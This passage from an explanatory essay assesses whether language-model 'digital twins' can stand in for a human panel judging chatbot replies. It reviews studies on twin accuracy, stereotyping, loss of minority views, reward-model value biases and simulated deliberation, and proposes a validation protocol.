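| Basis of the prediction | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 0.629 | 0.00 |
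| Language model with no personal information | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Demographics | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| All earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Adding hundreds of answers to the demographics did not significantly change accuracy but raised the correlation. Peng and colleagues give the example of two people who rate their lack of control at 2 and 4 out of 7. Demographic twins might answer 3 for both, while full twins might answer 3 and 5. Every twin is off by one point, but only the full twins get the order right.

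A correlation of 0.20 is still weak. GPT-5, DeepSeek and Gemini models did no better, and the best configuration, GPT-4.1 with its randomness turned off, reached 0.23.

The researchers group the twins' errors into five distortions. The first is insufficient individuation. Twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and a full twin's answers were closer to those of a model given no personal information than to those of the person it simulated. The second is stereotyping, as full twins' answers were even closer to those of twins given only demographics. Another is representation bias, as twins were most accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate politics and moderate religious attendance.

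The remaining two distortions, ideological bias and hyper-rationality, affect the content of the answers. The twins showed ideological bias by trusting other people more than the participants did, being more accepting of algorithmic hiring, and being less bothered by targeted advertising. A bias towards technology is a problem for a simulated panel on AI because every twin may share it. The twins showed hyper-rationality, the fifth distortion, by knowing facts that the participants they simulated didn't and avoiding some common reasoning errors.

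Correlations were higher on questions about people's dealings with technology and lower on political questions and judgments of whether something is good or bad. Verdicts on chatbot replies involve some of all three, so these results don't show whether the correlation for a panel would be above or below the average.

### Stable differences that twins miss

A low correlation could mean that people answer too erratically for anyone to predict, or that the twins miss something stable. Ahn and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by rescoring existing predictions in four datasets, including 18 of Peng's 19 studies, and comparing them with the case-average baseline.

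| Dataset | Accuracy of the language model | Accuracy of the case-average baseline | De-meaned R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| New studies by Peng and colleagues | 75.8 | 76.9 | 4.4% |
| Original Twin-2K-500 survey | 72.7 | 75.6 | 5.3% |
| US election survey, 2016 | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.8% |
| SocSci210 (social science experiments), studies absent from training | 71.4 | 73.3 | 1.8% |

The baseline was more accurate in all four comparisons, by between one and three points. Accuracy is defined differently across rows, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful. The predictions did contain a small personal component, though. When the researchers randomly reassigned each person's predictions in the 18 studies to somebody else, de-meaned R² fell from 4.4 per cent to at most 0.04 per cent across 10,000 reassignments.

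The Twin-2K-500 participants had answered 49 of the questions twice, about four weeks apart. From these answers, Ahn and colleagues estimated that 61.2 per cent of the variance in people's departures from the average was stable, which is the retest ceiling for de-meaned R² on those questions. The twins' de-meaned R² was 5.3 per cent, about 9 per cent of that ceiling, so the participants' inconsistency explains little of the twins' failure.

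The researchers then divided the stable part, 61.2 points, in two. Some people's general tendency to give higher answers than others to most questions accounted for 6.4 points. The other 54.8 were specific to the combination of person and question, as when someone likes jazz more than most people do but cilantro less. The twins recovered about a third of the general tendency but only a tenth of the specific part. People's own earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58 per cent of the specific part, so much of it is predictable in principle.

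How much the twins recovered depended heavily on the subject. On ten questions about support for public policies, they captured 13.4 of the 55.7 points of variance that were stable and specific. On 29 other questions, they captured 0.4 of 49.7 points. This is mildly encouraging, because a panel's verdicts on AI behaviour are probably more like policy opinions than like the other items.

The records behind the twins contained some of the information missing from the twins' predictions. Ahn and colleagues fitted a ridge regression, a standard statistical method that keeps its weights small to avoid fitting noise, to those records. Its de-meaned R² was 9.0 per cent on the new studies and 15.4 per cent on the original survey, two to three times the twins' figures. But unlike the twins, the regression learned from other participants' answers to each question it predicted, so it was tested on new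 people but not on new questions.

Fine-tuning brought the spread of the twins' answers closer to the human spread but made the twins worse at capturing individual differences. On the new studies, a version of GPT-4.1 trained on participants' earlier answers produced 93 per cent of the human spread on a typical question, up from 63 per cent, but its recovery of the part specific to person and question fell from 4.3 points to 1.7. A developer who checked only the spread would therefore have chosen the model that represented individuals less well. In the original survey, a smaller model's recovery of that part fell from 5.7 points to 0.5 after fine-tuning.

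SocSci210 shows how much a fine-tuned model's score can depend on whether the test studies were in its training data. One such model had a de-meaned R² of 7.6 per cent on the 170 studies it was trained on and 0.7 per cent on 40 others. An untuned commercial model scored 1.5 per cent on the first set and 1.8 per cent on the second.

Other studies with simple baselines found similar results. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) gave four language models people's demographics and compared the models' predictions with a table of the most common answer in each demographic group. The models at best matched the table's accuracy on US attitudes, and were 11 to 22 points less accurate on values in 63 countries. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested personality predictions and found that many models with low average error made predictions close to what is typical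 of people in general.

Simulated panelists sometimes predict poorly because the records they are given contain too little information. *Probable but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) tested fourteen models that output a probability for each point on a rating scale. All of them predicted individuals' answers less accurately than the other respondents' answer frequencies did. But a regression fitted to the same profiles, which listed details such as age, education and job, improved on those frequencies by only 1.0 per cent, so no model could have done much better with such profiles.

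### Why the interview twins did better

Park and colleagues' twins seem to contradict all this. Using interviews and survey answers, they closed two thirds of the gap in accuracy between guessing the most common answer and people's own answers on a retest, while the Twin-2K-500 twins scored below their baseline.

Part of the difference comes from scoring. Park and colleagues counted only exact matches on the General Social Survey, and guessing the most common answer scored 20 points below the retest figure. The Twin-2K-500 evaluation gave partial credit for near misses, which favours predictions in the middle of the scale, and the case average came within six points of the retest. Scoring also explains why two evaluations of the same Twin-2K-500 twins reached opposite conclusions. The original evaluation reported accuracy as a share of retest accuracy, and on that measure the twins score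 89 per cent, compared with 93 for the case average.

Scoring can't explain all of the difference between the two studies' results, because Park and colleagues also repeated one of Peng's comparisons and found the reverse. Their twins with the most personal information agreed more often with the person than with a twin that had none. A newer language model may have helped, but the inputs were also much closer to the questions. Park's twins had the person's answers to related questions from the same survey, plus the interview, whereas Peng's twins had to predict opinions about hiring algorithms from personality scales and reasoning tests.

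The advantage disappeared in the economic games, which had little to do with Park's records. There, the fullest twins did no better than the average choice, as one would expect from Ahn's analysis. The two bodies of work are compatible if the most important factor is how relevant the known answers are to the new question. Nobody has yet tested this by varying the inputs, questions and scoring in one experiment.

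### From survey answers to verdicts on AI replies

Choices between replies are in one respect a harder test than survey ratings. Which reply is labeled A is arbitrary, so the developer learns nothing from a panelist's general tendency to choose A. All the stable differences between panelists then depend on both the person and the case, and the survey twins recovered that kind of difference worst. But these differences include steady tastes, such as a preference for replies that do what the user asked, and forty verdicts on chatbot replies may reveal those tastes better than a personality test would.

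The jury-learning experiment provides the most favourable evidence for predicting known people's judgments on new cases. Giving the model the annotators' identities reduced its error on unseen comments by about a third. But the annotators gave ratings, and some people rate everything as more toxic than others do. Part of the gain may come from learning how high or low each person tends to rate, which has no equivalent when people choose between A and B.

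*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) is closer to a panel's moral choices. It uses the decisions of 132 people who each judged 40 pairs of patients. The researchers trained models on 30 decisions per person and tested them on the other ten. The best fine-tuned language model predicted 76.7 per cent of the test decisions correctly, up from 58.0 before training, and a simple decision tree reached 77.6. None of these models had information about who was deciding, so the results show how accurate a model can be when it predicts the same choice for everybody. The researchers also tried personalising language models by including a few of each person's decisions in the prompt, but report that this failed to recover individual preferences.

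Baseline scores are also high in tests on chatbot replies. Reward models score 70 to 75 per cent on *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) without seeing any user's profile, because what a particular user wants often overlaps with what makes a reply good in general.

A person's own rating habits can also be a hard baseline to beat. *Can Your AI Twin Meet People for You?* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested twins of 710 people who had rated how much they liked strangers after video calls. The twins' ratings of new partners correlated at 0.23 to 0.24 with their owners' ratings. Giving each twin its owner's average past rating raised the correlation to 0.28, but a simple statistical combination of the past ratings and the twin's original rating reached 0.30. When the prompt contained another person's history instead, the correlation fell to about zero. The twins had anchored on the average they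 were given instead of weighing it against the information they had about the partner.

None of these studies tests whether models of individual members predict a representative panel's value-laden verdicts better than the average verdict on each case does. PRISM can't be used for this test, because when only one person judges a prompt, the average is just that person's verdict. The Community Alignment data could be used, since some of its prompts have verdicts from ten or more people. Until someone runs the test, the survey results give reason to doubt that a simulated panel captures its members, but they don't show how far it would fall short.

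### A validation protocol for the panel

The organiser of the invented panel can run the missing test for about an hour and a quarter of each panelist's time.

1. **Define the pool.** The developer lists the 200,000 cases that need labels and draws 100 at random. The original 300 cases won't do, because the organiser may have picked them for being interesting.
2. **Freeze the simulation.** The developer fixes the language model, prompts and fitted parameters, and stores predicted probabilities for all 200 panelists on the 100 cases before anyone judges them.
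3. **Collect verdicts.** Each panelist judges 20 of the cases. This gives 4,000 verdicts, or 40 per case.
4. **Repeat some.** Two weeks later, each panelist judges five of her 20 cases again, with the replies in a new order. The correlation between first and second departures from the case average estimates the ceiling for de-meaned R².
5. **Run the baselines.** These are the case average without the panelist's own verdict, a pooled reward model, the same language model without records, and the simulation with each panelist's records swapped for somebody else's.
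6. **Score each target separately.** For individuals, the developer computes de-meaned R² and the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the verdict. If a twin gives A a probability of 0.7, it scores 0.09 when the panelist chooses A and 0.49 when she chooses B, and lower is better. For the distribution, the developer compares predicted and real shares, and for the outcome, winners.
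7. **Test for leakage.** The developer reports results separately for cases that closely resemble one of the original 300.

When 40 of the 200 panelists judge an evenly split case, sampling error typically puts their recorded share seven points away from the full panel's, so even a perfect simulation of the full panel would appear to be wrong by that much. Margins of error should come from resampling both people and cases, because 20 verdicts from one person are not 20 independent observations.

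The organiser should write down the pass marks before seeing any results, and they should depend on the use.

| Intended use | Minimum result |
|---|---|
| Labelling the winning reply | More correct winners than the pooled reward model and the language model without records |
| Training on vote shares | A smaller error in the shares than either of those, after allowing for sampling error |
| Changing members' weights | A better Brier score than the pooled reward model, and a de-meaned R² well above the result with swapped records |

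Suppose the simulation picks more correct winners than either rival, but its de-meaned R² is 4 per cent against a ceiling of 50 per cent. The developer could reasonably use it to label winning replies. The organiser should not use it to estimate the effect of counting older panelists double, because the simulated older panelists would carry very little information about the real ones. A new language model, a changed prompt or a different source of cases would require a fresh draw and another round of verdicts.

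## Whose views are lost

A simulated panel can do well on average and still be repeatedly wrong about the same people. Suppose one person in ten cares much more than the rest about keeping families together and usually prefers replies like B. That view could disappear from the training labels in four ways. People who hold it may never have joined the panel. They may have joined but given so few verdicts that the model predicts average verdicts for them. The underlying language model may distort the predictions through its bias toward certain opinions or a stereotype of people like them. Even correct predictions may have no effect, because the majority outvotes these people under the voting rule or a cleaning step removes their predicted verdicts. Each loss needs its own test, since recruiting more people won't help much if the voting rule is the cause.

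### People who never joined

A random panel of 200 would almost certainly include some members of a group that makes up a tenth of the public. But if only one person in 200 holds a view, the chance that nobody on the panel holds it is 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. Real panels also miss people who decline to join. Someone who distrusts AI companies may refuse an invitation to advise one, and matching the panel to the census by age, sex and region won't restore that view if distrustful people decline whatever their age, sex or region.

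The organiser can't detect this gap by holding back some of the panel's verdicts for testing, because the people missing from the panel are missing from the test data too. Detecting it takes outside evidence. A cheap check is to ask panelists a few attitude questions from a large survey with a better response rate and compare their answers with the survey's. A stronger check is to go back to some of the people who declined to take part, pay them to judge 20 cases each, and compare their verdicts with the simulated panel's.

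Weighting is a weak remedy when a group has very few panelists. If a group should have ten seats but has only one, counting its panelist ten times makes the group's simulated view depend on one person's 40 verdicts.

### How a minority with few verdicts disappears

Suppose the family-minded tenth did join, as 20 of the 200 panelists, but worked long shifts and judged only 5 cases each. The other 180 judged 40 each. The developer fits the earlier model with two basis rewards, in which w is a panelist's weight on doing what the user asked and 1 − w is her weight on protecting family ties. In the case of the ill mother, A's lead is 4w − 2, so a panelist with w below 0.5 is more likely to choose B. Let the true w be 0.7 for the 180 and 0.3 for the 20, which makes the panel's average 0.66.

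Five verdicts give a noisy fit, so the developer shrinks it towards the panel's average. With the variances from the earlier shrinkage example, a panelist's own fit gets a weight of n/(n + 9) after n verdicts. For one of the 20 whose five verdicts happen to give a fit of exactly 0.3, the estimate is

$$\hat w = \frac{5}{14}\times 0.30 + \frac{9}{14}\times 0.66 \approx 0.53$$

and the model predicts that she will choose A.

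| | The 180, with 40 verdicts each | The 20, with 5 verdicts each |
|---|---|---|
| True weight w | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Weight after shrinkage | 0.69 | 0.53 |
| True chance of choosing A | 69% | 31% |
| Predicted chance of choosing A | 68% | 53% |
| Predicted verdict | A | A |

If everyone's own fit is this accurate, the simulated panel votes 200 to 0 for A, although 20 panelists lean towards B. Real fits would vary around 0.3, and about six of the 20 would by chance stay below 0.5 after shrinkage. B would then get 3 per cent of the predicted votes instead of 10 per cent.

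Every step is statistically sensible. For a randomly drawn panelist with five verdicts, shrinkage cuts the expected squared error in w from 0.026 to 0.009, and choosing the likelier verdict then minimises the expected number of wrong predictions. But for the 20, shrinkage raises that error from 0.026 to 0.057. The formula assumes that record length is unrelated to a panelist's views, and in this panel the people with short records are the ones with the unusual view.

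Keeping probabilities instead of verdicts gives a total close to the true one, 67 per cent for A compared with 65. But the gap between the two groups has shrunk from 38 points to 15, so an organiser who gave the 20 more weight would see far too little change.

The developer can detect the problem by taking panelists with 40 verdicts, deleting all but five at random, and refitting the model. If those with unusual views then get the majority's predictions, the same has probably happened to panelists who gave only five. In the example, three more verdicts from each of the 20 would bring the typical estimate down to 0.49, just low enough for the model to predict B. Shrinking each panelist's estimate towards the average of their own group would also work, but the organiser would have to know who belongs to that group, and demographic records seldom show how someone feels about families.

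### Rare views and demographic groups

Because of that last difficulty, a simulation can look fair across demographic groups and still represent people with unusual opinions poorly. Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, found this pattern in the LISS panel, a long-running survey of Dutch households. They gave three language models 34 background facts about each person. Most designs also included a summary of the person's answers from before 2023, and sometimes the most relevant answers themselves. The models predicted the person's later answers in two tasks, each with 500 people.

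On the recurring core surveys, a model given no personal information matched 48 per cent of answers exactly, and the best designs matched 51 to 54 per cent. Accuracy hardly varied by gender, age group or household stage. For each way of building the personas, the groups' accuracy differed from the overall figure by about 2 per cent or less on average.

The researchers then sorted people by how common their answers were and questions by how much people disagreed. Predictions were best for people with common answers on questions that divided few respondents, and worst for people with rare answers on divisive questions. Some of this is unavoidable, because a method that gave everybody the most common answer would show the same pattern. Jia and colleagues left that baseline out because it requires real answers to the target questions. So the study is good evidence about who gets the worst predictions,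 but it doesn't establish that personas predict these people's answers less accurately than a simpler method would.

The audit also provides little evidence about people with short records, because the researchers favoured those who had answered the most questions within each demographic group. People like the shift workers were therefore the least likely to enter the sample. An organiser who repeats the audit should group panelists by the length of their records and how often they dissent, as well as by age and sex.

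### Opinions the language model already has

Both families of simulated panelist usually start from a language model, and its leanings can survive training on human verdicts. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examined ten leading open reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. Each model scored thousands of one-word answers to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama-based models gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement and freedom, and the Gemma-based ones to words about love and relationships. The original Llama and Gemma models already differed in the same way.

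The researchers trained small versions of Llama and Gemma as reward models, using identical data and settings, to see whether human preferences would remove the gap. The gap narrowed, but largely closing it took roughly 100,000 preference pairs. Another team's models, trained with a method designed to preserve more of the original language model, still showed a wide gap after more than 630,000 pairs.

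The invented panel has 8,000 verdicts, fewer than the smallest training set in that experiment (about 13,000). The mother case also sets freedom directly against family, so the choice between Llama and Gemma could shift the prediction towards A or B. The size of that shift is uncertain because one-word answers differ greatly from full replies.

A developer can measure the tilt by fitting the same verdicts on two unrelated base models and comparing the simulated panels. Any disagreement between the panels comes from the base models, since the verdicts are the same. The test can't detect leanings that both models share, and there is evidence that some are shared. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, compared seven open reward models with the answers of 60 demographic groups to US opinion surveys. Some models matched the groups more closely overall than other models did, but they tended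 to rank the groups in a similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. They agreed best with people from the American South and people with less formal education.

Those models date from 2024 or earlier, so the particular ranking may no longer hold. It is also nearly the reverse of what Peng and colleagues found for digital twins, which were most accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate views. The two studies measure different things (a model's default opinions and its predictions of individuals), but together they suggest an organiser can't assume which groups a simulation will favour.

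The remaining test is to compare predicted and real verdicts group by group, keeping the sign of the error. The validation round described earlier would produce 400 verdicts from the 20 family-minded panelists. That is probably enough to detect an average lean of ten points, but not to draw conclusions about a single case, which only about four of them would have judged. Each category also has to be scored separately. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, a 2026 evaluation of leading open reward models, found that they avoided racial and religious stereotypes but preferred gender and occupational ones, and that the two tendencies cancelled out in the overall score.

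### A group's average and its disagreements

A simulation can get a group's average opinion wrong, or it can get the average right but lose the disagreement within the group. Suppose ten members of a group rate a reply 2 out of 5 and ten rate it 4. If all 20 simulated members rate it 3, the average is right but the disagreement is lost. If ten rate it 3 and ten rate it 5, the disagreement is preserved but the average is one point too high. The two errors can't be separated when members make a single choice between two replies, because the share choosing A also determines how much the group disagrees. An organiser needs ratings or several cases to tell them apart.

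In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) tested for both errors with 3,200 participants and 16 identities, such as "Black woman", "Generation Z" and "person with impaired vision". Four language models answered open questions in the role of someone with each identity. People with that identity answered for themselves, and people without it answered as they imagined someone with it would.

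The first error, which Wang and colleagues call misportrayal, is that the models sound more like outsiders imitating a group than like its members. On a question about what life is like for the group in the United States, the models' answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations in 18 of 24 comparisons for people with impaired vision and 16 of 24 for non-binary people. When GPT-4 answered a question about immigration as someone with impaired vision, it mentioned not being able to see the crowds at the border. The researchers attribute this error to training text, which often mentions an identity when outsiders discuss it but rarely records the author's identity.

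Flattening, the loss of disagreement, was more widespread. All four models gave less varied answers than people did on every question, by nearly every measure. When the researchers sorted answers into five categories, 100 answers from GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 typically covered only three of them. Raising the randomness setting did not fix this, because GPT-4's answers became incoherent before they became as varied in meaning as people's.

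For a panel that judges chatbot replies, flattening is the greater worry. The researchers found no misportrayal when participants and models judged whether messages were toxic, which is closer to a panel's work than writing an essay about one's identity. The models were also from 2023 and were given only a label, whereas a digital twin has a person's own record. But a newer model can also match averages better than variety. In *Beyond Averages*, Moon, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models repeat an unpublished 2010 experiment on how many packets of instant noodles Koreans would buy under 12 promotions. Gemini 2.5 Pro best tracked how the average changed between promotions. However, its predicted spread of quantities was more than twice as far from the real one as that of a baseline that repeated the overall human distribution for every promotion.

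Even a correct spread on every question doesn't guarantee the right people. A simulated public can contain the right number of opponents of abortion and the right number of supporters of open borders, but nobody who is both. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, devised a measure of this loss, the respondent coverage gap. They treat each person's answers to 100 questions as one profile and find the distance from each real person to the most similar simulated one. If H is the set of real people and G the simulated set, the gap is

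$$\mathrm{RCG} = \frac{d^{95}_{H \to G}}{d^{95}_{H \to H}}$$

where d⁹⁵ is the 95th percentile of these distances, so that the measure focuses on the people the simulation covers worst. The denominator is the same quantity for each real person's nearest real neighbour. A value of 1 means that the simulated public covers real people as well as another human sample would.

Kumagae and Kaneko tested six language models on two US surveys. The models simulated people with given demographics, and the prompt included at most three of each person's earlier answers.

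| Source of the simulated people | World Values Survey | American National Election Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Six language models | 1.20–1.28 | 1.28–1.37 |
| The same, adjusted to match the real shares on each question | 1.13–1.15 | 1.18–1.23 |
| Each answer drawn separately from the real shares | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Statistical model that also fits correlations between pairs of questions | 1.04 | 1.09 |

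All six models covered real people worse than a method that drew each answer independently, ignoring any correlation between a person's opinions. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the statistical methods used the real answers. But even the models adjusted using the real share of people giving each answer did worse than the method that fitted correlations. Some models stayed close to typical people and left others uncovered. On the election survey, other models produced people unlike any real respondent. Coverage improved only slowly as the models generated more people. With 10,000 simulated people for every 100 real ones, the three models tested at that size still scored above 1.

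These simulated people weren't based on real people's records, so twins based on a real panelist's 40 verdicts might do better. The invented organiser can't easily check this with the validation round, because any two panelists share only about four cases. If all 200 panelists judged the same 20 cases, the organiser could compare whole profiles.

### The Digital Twin Evaluation Framework

The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works on public input into AI, has designed a benchmark that measures how well language models predict the opinions of demographic groups. It compares their predictions with responses from the organization's Global Dialogues, a series of surveys and online deliberations about AI with participants in more than 70 countries.

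The Collective Intelligence Project's *The Digital Twin Evaluation Framework* illustrates the procedure with young urban women in the United States. The prompt describes the group and gives its real answers to earlier questions, for instance that 70 per cent find an emotional bond with a pet completely acceptable. The model then predicts what share of the group will choose each answer to a new question, such as whether a bond with an AI chatbot is acceptable, and the evaluator compares these predictions with the real shares. The framework assesses how accurate the predictions are, whether they improve when the model has more information about the group, and whether they are equally good for different populations.

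Asking for the whole distribution is a sound choice, because a model that predicts only the majority view will score badly on a divided group. But the method compares shares one question at a time, so it can't detect whether individuals or combinations of views are lost. Small groups are also harder to assess, because sampling error makes their recorded shares unreliable and a low score may only reflect a noisy benchmark. Splitting each group's respondents at random and measuring how well one half predicts the other would show how much error to expect from a perfect model.

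The organisation planned a public leaderboard, and its review of 2025, *Democracy and AI*, reports that the framework was running on its evaluation platform, Weval. Neither post gives any scores, so the framework has no published findings yet. eWEEK's *The Quiet Rise of Synthetic Public Opinion in Government* (2025) points out that there is no shared standard for what counts as representative enough, so even with scores, someone would still have to decide what is sufficient.

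### Outvoted or removed

Even perfect predictions can leave a minority without influence. If the 20 family-minded panelists choose B and the other 180 choose A, majority vote correctly gives A. If this happens on every case about families, all the labels favour A even though a tenth of the verdicts favoured B, and the policy learns as though the panel had been unanimous.

The 20 can change a majority outcome only when the others are closely divided. If all 20 choose B, they turn a win for A into a win for B when between 91 and 99 of the other 180 chose A. The organiser can measure their influence by applying the voting rule to real verdicts with and without the group and counting the labels that change. The verdicts need to be real because a simulation that had already lost the group would also show no change. If the count is zero over hundreds of cases, recording vote shares would preserve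 more of what the panel said than recording only the winners.

Minority views can also be lost before the vote. A developer who discards panelists for disagreeing too often with everyone else, assuming they are careless, will also discard sincere dissenters. CoVal-core's removal of conflicting criteria had a similar effect on written values. Comparing the people or criteria removed with those kept can show whether this has happened. The organiser can tell a careless panelist from a dissenter by showing the panelist some cases again, since a dissenter will mostly give the same verdicts.

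### Seats and weights set in the open

Supporters of individual models can reply that a pooled reward model also loses minority views, and that nobody can see or correct the loss. The example supports them. The 20 panelists with short records are a tenth of the panel but supplied only 100 of the 7,300 verdicts, or 1.4 per cent of the pooled model's data. A simulated panel gives them 20 of its 200 seats, however few cases they judged. The organiser can also announce that these panelists will count double, or choose the seats directly, as moderators did in jury learning.

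This advantage depends on what the simulated panelists in those seats predict. After shrinkage, the typical simulated member of the minority votes for A, so doubling the group's weight would mostly add votes for A. The organiser would then strengthen the majority while claiming to strengthen the minority. With eight verdicts from each member instead of five, the typical simulated member votes for B, and the extra weight works as intended.

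Labeling a seat with an identity isn't enough either. Elle tried three kinds of prompt that told reward models which demographic group to answer for, and none reliably brought the models' opinions closer to that group's. The jury-learning models that improved predictions for poorly served annotators had learned from those annotators' own ratings.

Individual models protect a minority better than a pooled model does when members of that minority are on the panel, real verdicts confirm that the simulation captures how they differ from the rest, and the voting rule lets that difference affect the labels. The organiser should also fix the seats and weights before seeing the predicted outcomes, because someone who can adjust them afterwards can often find weights that give the result they wanted.

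## Simulating deliberation and changes of mind

The panelists in the invented example judged their cases alone, so the record contains only their initial views. An organiser may care more about a panelist's considered view, the one she would hold after learning about the subject and discussing it with other panelists. In the case of the ill mother, for example, a panelist might read what therapists have observed about estranged families, then hear another panelist describe how his own parent used an illness to regain control of him.

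A model fitted to first views has no data on how anyone reacts to what they hear in deliberation. Two panelists can have identical records even though one has thought about family duty for years and the other went with her first impression. The second is more likely to change her mind. Suppose the simulation predicts all 200 first views correctly, with 110 for A and 90 for B. If discussion then moves 30 people from A to B and 10 from B to A, the panel's considered judgment favors B by 110 to 90.

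Deliberation changes real groups' views more on some issues than on others. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024), 200 UK residents deliberated in small groups with an AI mediator. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60 to 75 per cent and support for easier asylum rose from 39 to 51 per cent, while views on Brexit didn't change. A fixed correction to participants' initial views would not reproduce this pattern.

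Information and discussion may also have different effects. In a deliberative poll, a method that the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s, a random sample of citizens answers questions, reads balanced material, discusses it in small groups, questions experts and then answers again. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) took 65 proposals from four such polls, including a 2023 forum on how chatbots should behave. They had 4,088 Americans chat with an AI model either about some of the proposals or about travel. Chats about the proposals shifted average opinion in much the same directions as the polls had. The polls also brought people's opinions closer together and narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans, but the chats did neither.

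A simulated deliberation therefore has to reproduce where people start, how they respond to information and to each other, and where they end up. If it reproduces only their final positions, the match may be a coincidence that won't recur on the next case.

### Responses to a briefing

*Before You Poll with LLMs* (Wali and Tayyab, 2026) tested how simulated voters respond to information, using America in One Room, a 2019 deliberative poll of about 520 US voters. The study gave five language models 13 demographic facts about each participant they simulated. The models answered the poll's questions as that person, then answered again with the briefing material in the prompt.

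The simulations failed most obviously on five questions about supporters of the other party, such as whether those supporters think clearly. On a scale from 0 to 10, real participants' hostility fell by 0.21. Hostility rose by 0.50 among the voters simulated by GPT-5.1 and hardly changed among those simulated by DeepSeek V3. With the other three models, it fell by 1.04 to 1.42, five to seven times the human change.

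Wali and Tayyab then replaced the briefing with encyclopedia articles on subjects such as the history of pasta. Simulated hostility fell by 0.75 with both models they tested, more than three times as much as the whole event had reduced it in real people. So a before-and-after difference in a simulation may have little to do with the briefing's content. Any organiser can easily run this check by replacing the briefing with an irrelevant text of the same length.

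The comparison with people is inexact because the human participants also held discussions, while the models only received the briefing, and partisan hostility is an unusual subject for a panel. The 47 policy questions are closer to a panel's work, and on 12 of them GPT-5.1 moved in the opposite direction from people.

### Debates that need no other participants

*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough test of simulated discussion so far. It started with 640 fictional Koreans, balanced by sex, age, education and region, each with a written life story. Six language models answered eight policy questions in these roles. The questions came from national surveys, so the researchers could compare the answers with those of real Koreans.

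The personas' starting views were already inaccurate. With the main model, GPT-6-sol, the share choosing a given position differed from the survey's by an average of 29 percentage points across demographic groups. On housing, 98 per cent of the personas preferred looser income limits on home loans to special provisions for young families, compared with 53 per cent of survey respondents. Where the survey showed one group favouring a position more than another, the personas differed in the same direction in 49 of 110 comparisons and in the opposite direction in 51. The average gap per question was 41 points with no persona and 30 with four demographic facts, and using a full life story did not reduce it further (31 points).

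The personas were also too alike. In one version of the survey, respondents picked their first and second choices from eight or nine options. Two real people of the same sex, age group, education and region picked the same pair 4 to 8 per cent of the time, while two personas matched on the same traits did so 46 to 47 per cent of the time.

Each of Jang and colleagues' debates had six personas, three starting on each side of a question. In each of three rounds, every persona contributed a few sentences, with the whole discussion so far in its prompt, and then privately chose a side. Depending on the model, between 41 and 50 per cent of personas ended on the opposite side from where they began. The transcripts looked like real deliberation, and the personas took up each other's points more often as the rounds went on.

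The researchers then ran the same personas in what they call a sealed monologue. Each persona still made three contributions, but its prompt contained only its own earlier ones. The table shows how many of the six personas simulated by GPT-6-sol ended on the first of the two positions, on average. Every room began with three personas on that position.

| Question | Debate | Sealed monologue |
|---|---|---|
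| Environment or economic growth | 5.70 | 5.70 |
| Penalties or voluntary action on pollution | 2.50 | 1.95 |
| Climate adaptation or energy transition | 5.95 | 6.00 |
| Renewables or recycling technology | 1.50 | 1.45 |
| Childcare or curriculum | 5.55 | 5.80 |
| Tax benefits or cash for parents | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Home loans or reserved housing | 5.70 | 5.55 |

On most questions, a room reached nearly the same result whether its members could read each other's arguments (a debate) or not (a monologue). Averaged over the questions, the difference was less than half a persona in five of the six models. The other participants had some influence. In individual rooms, a debate and a monologue differed by 0.32 personas more than two runs of the same monologue did, mainly on the pollution question, the only one that divided the 640 personas fairly evenly. But most of the changes of mind that a reader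 would credit to persuasion also happened in the monologues.

### Where simulated debaters drift

Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues (2024) had earlier suggested an explanation in *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates*. They staged debates between simulated Republicans and Democrats using models from 2023, and both sides drifted towards the position the model took when told only that it was an American. Simulated Republicans became more moderate even when they talked only to other Republicans, whereas real partisans tend to become more extreme among people who agree with them. When the researchers fine-tuned one model towards Republican opinions and left the personas unchanged, the debates shifted in the same direction. In a later test of this kind, *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), simulated Republicans again drifted towards a neutral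 participant, while simulated Democrats kept their positions.

The 2026 results complicate this explanation. Without a persona, GPT-6-sol chose climate adaptation over energy transition 1 per cent of the time, but 97 per cent of its personas chose adaptation, as did nearly everyone at the end of the debates. Opinion drifted towards the answer the model usually gives when playing a Korean citizen with a life story. A developer who measures only the model's opinion without a persona could therefore predict the wrong direction of drift.

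A one-line reminder of each persona's starting position can almost stop the drift. When Jang and colleagues added one to the first-round prompt, the share changing sides fell from 48 per cent to zero with GPT-6-sol, and from between 40 and 49 per cent to between 1 and 15 per cent with the other models. The effect seems to depend on keeping the persona's own earlier contributions in the prompt. When the researchers removed them for the private survey, between 14 and 65 per cent changed sides again.

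An organiser who uses a simulation to forecast how many panelists would change their minds can get an answer of nearly half or nearly none by adding or deleting one sentence. The quality of the transcript won't show which answer is closer to the truth, because rooms in which nobody changed their mind scored at least as well on reasoning, respect and engagement with others as rooms in which many did.

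### The Shin-Kori poll

Jang and colleagues also compared simulated deliberation with real deliberation. In 2017, a panel of 471 South Koreans considered whether to resume or halt construction of two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. Panel members answered surveys before receiving information, after presentations and study materials, and after a three-day session.

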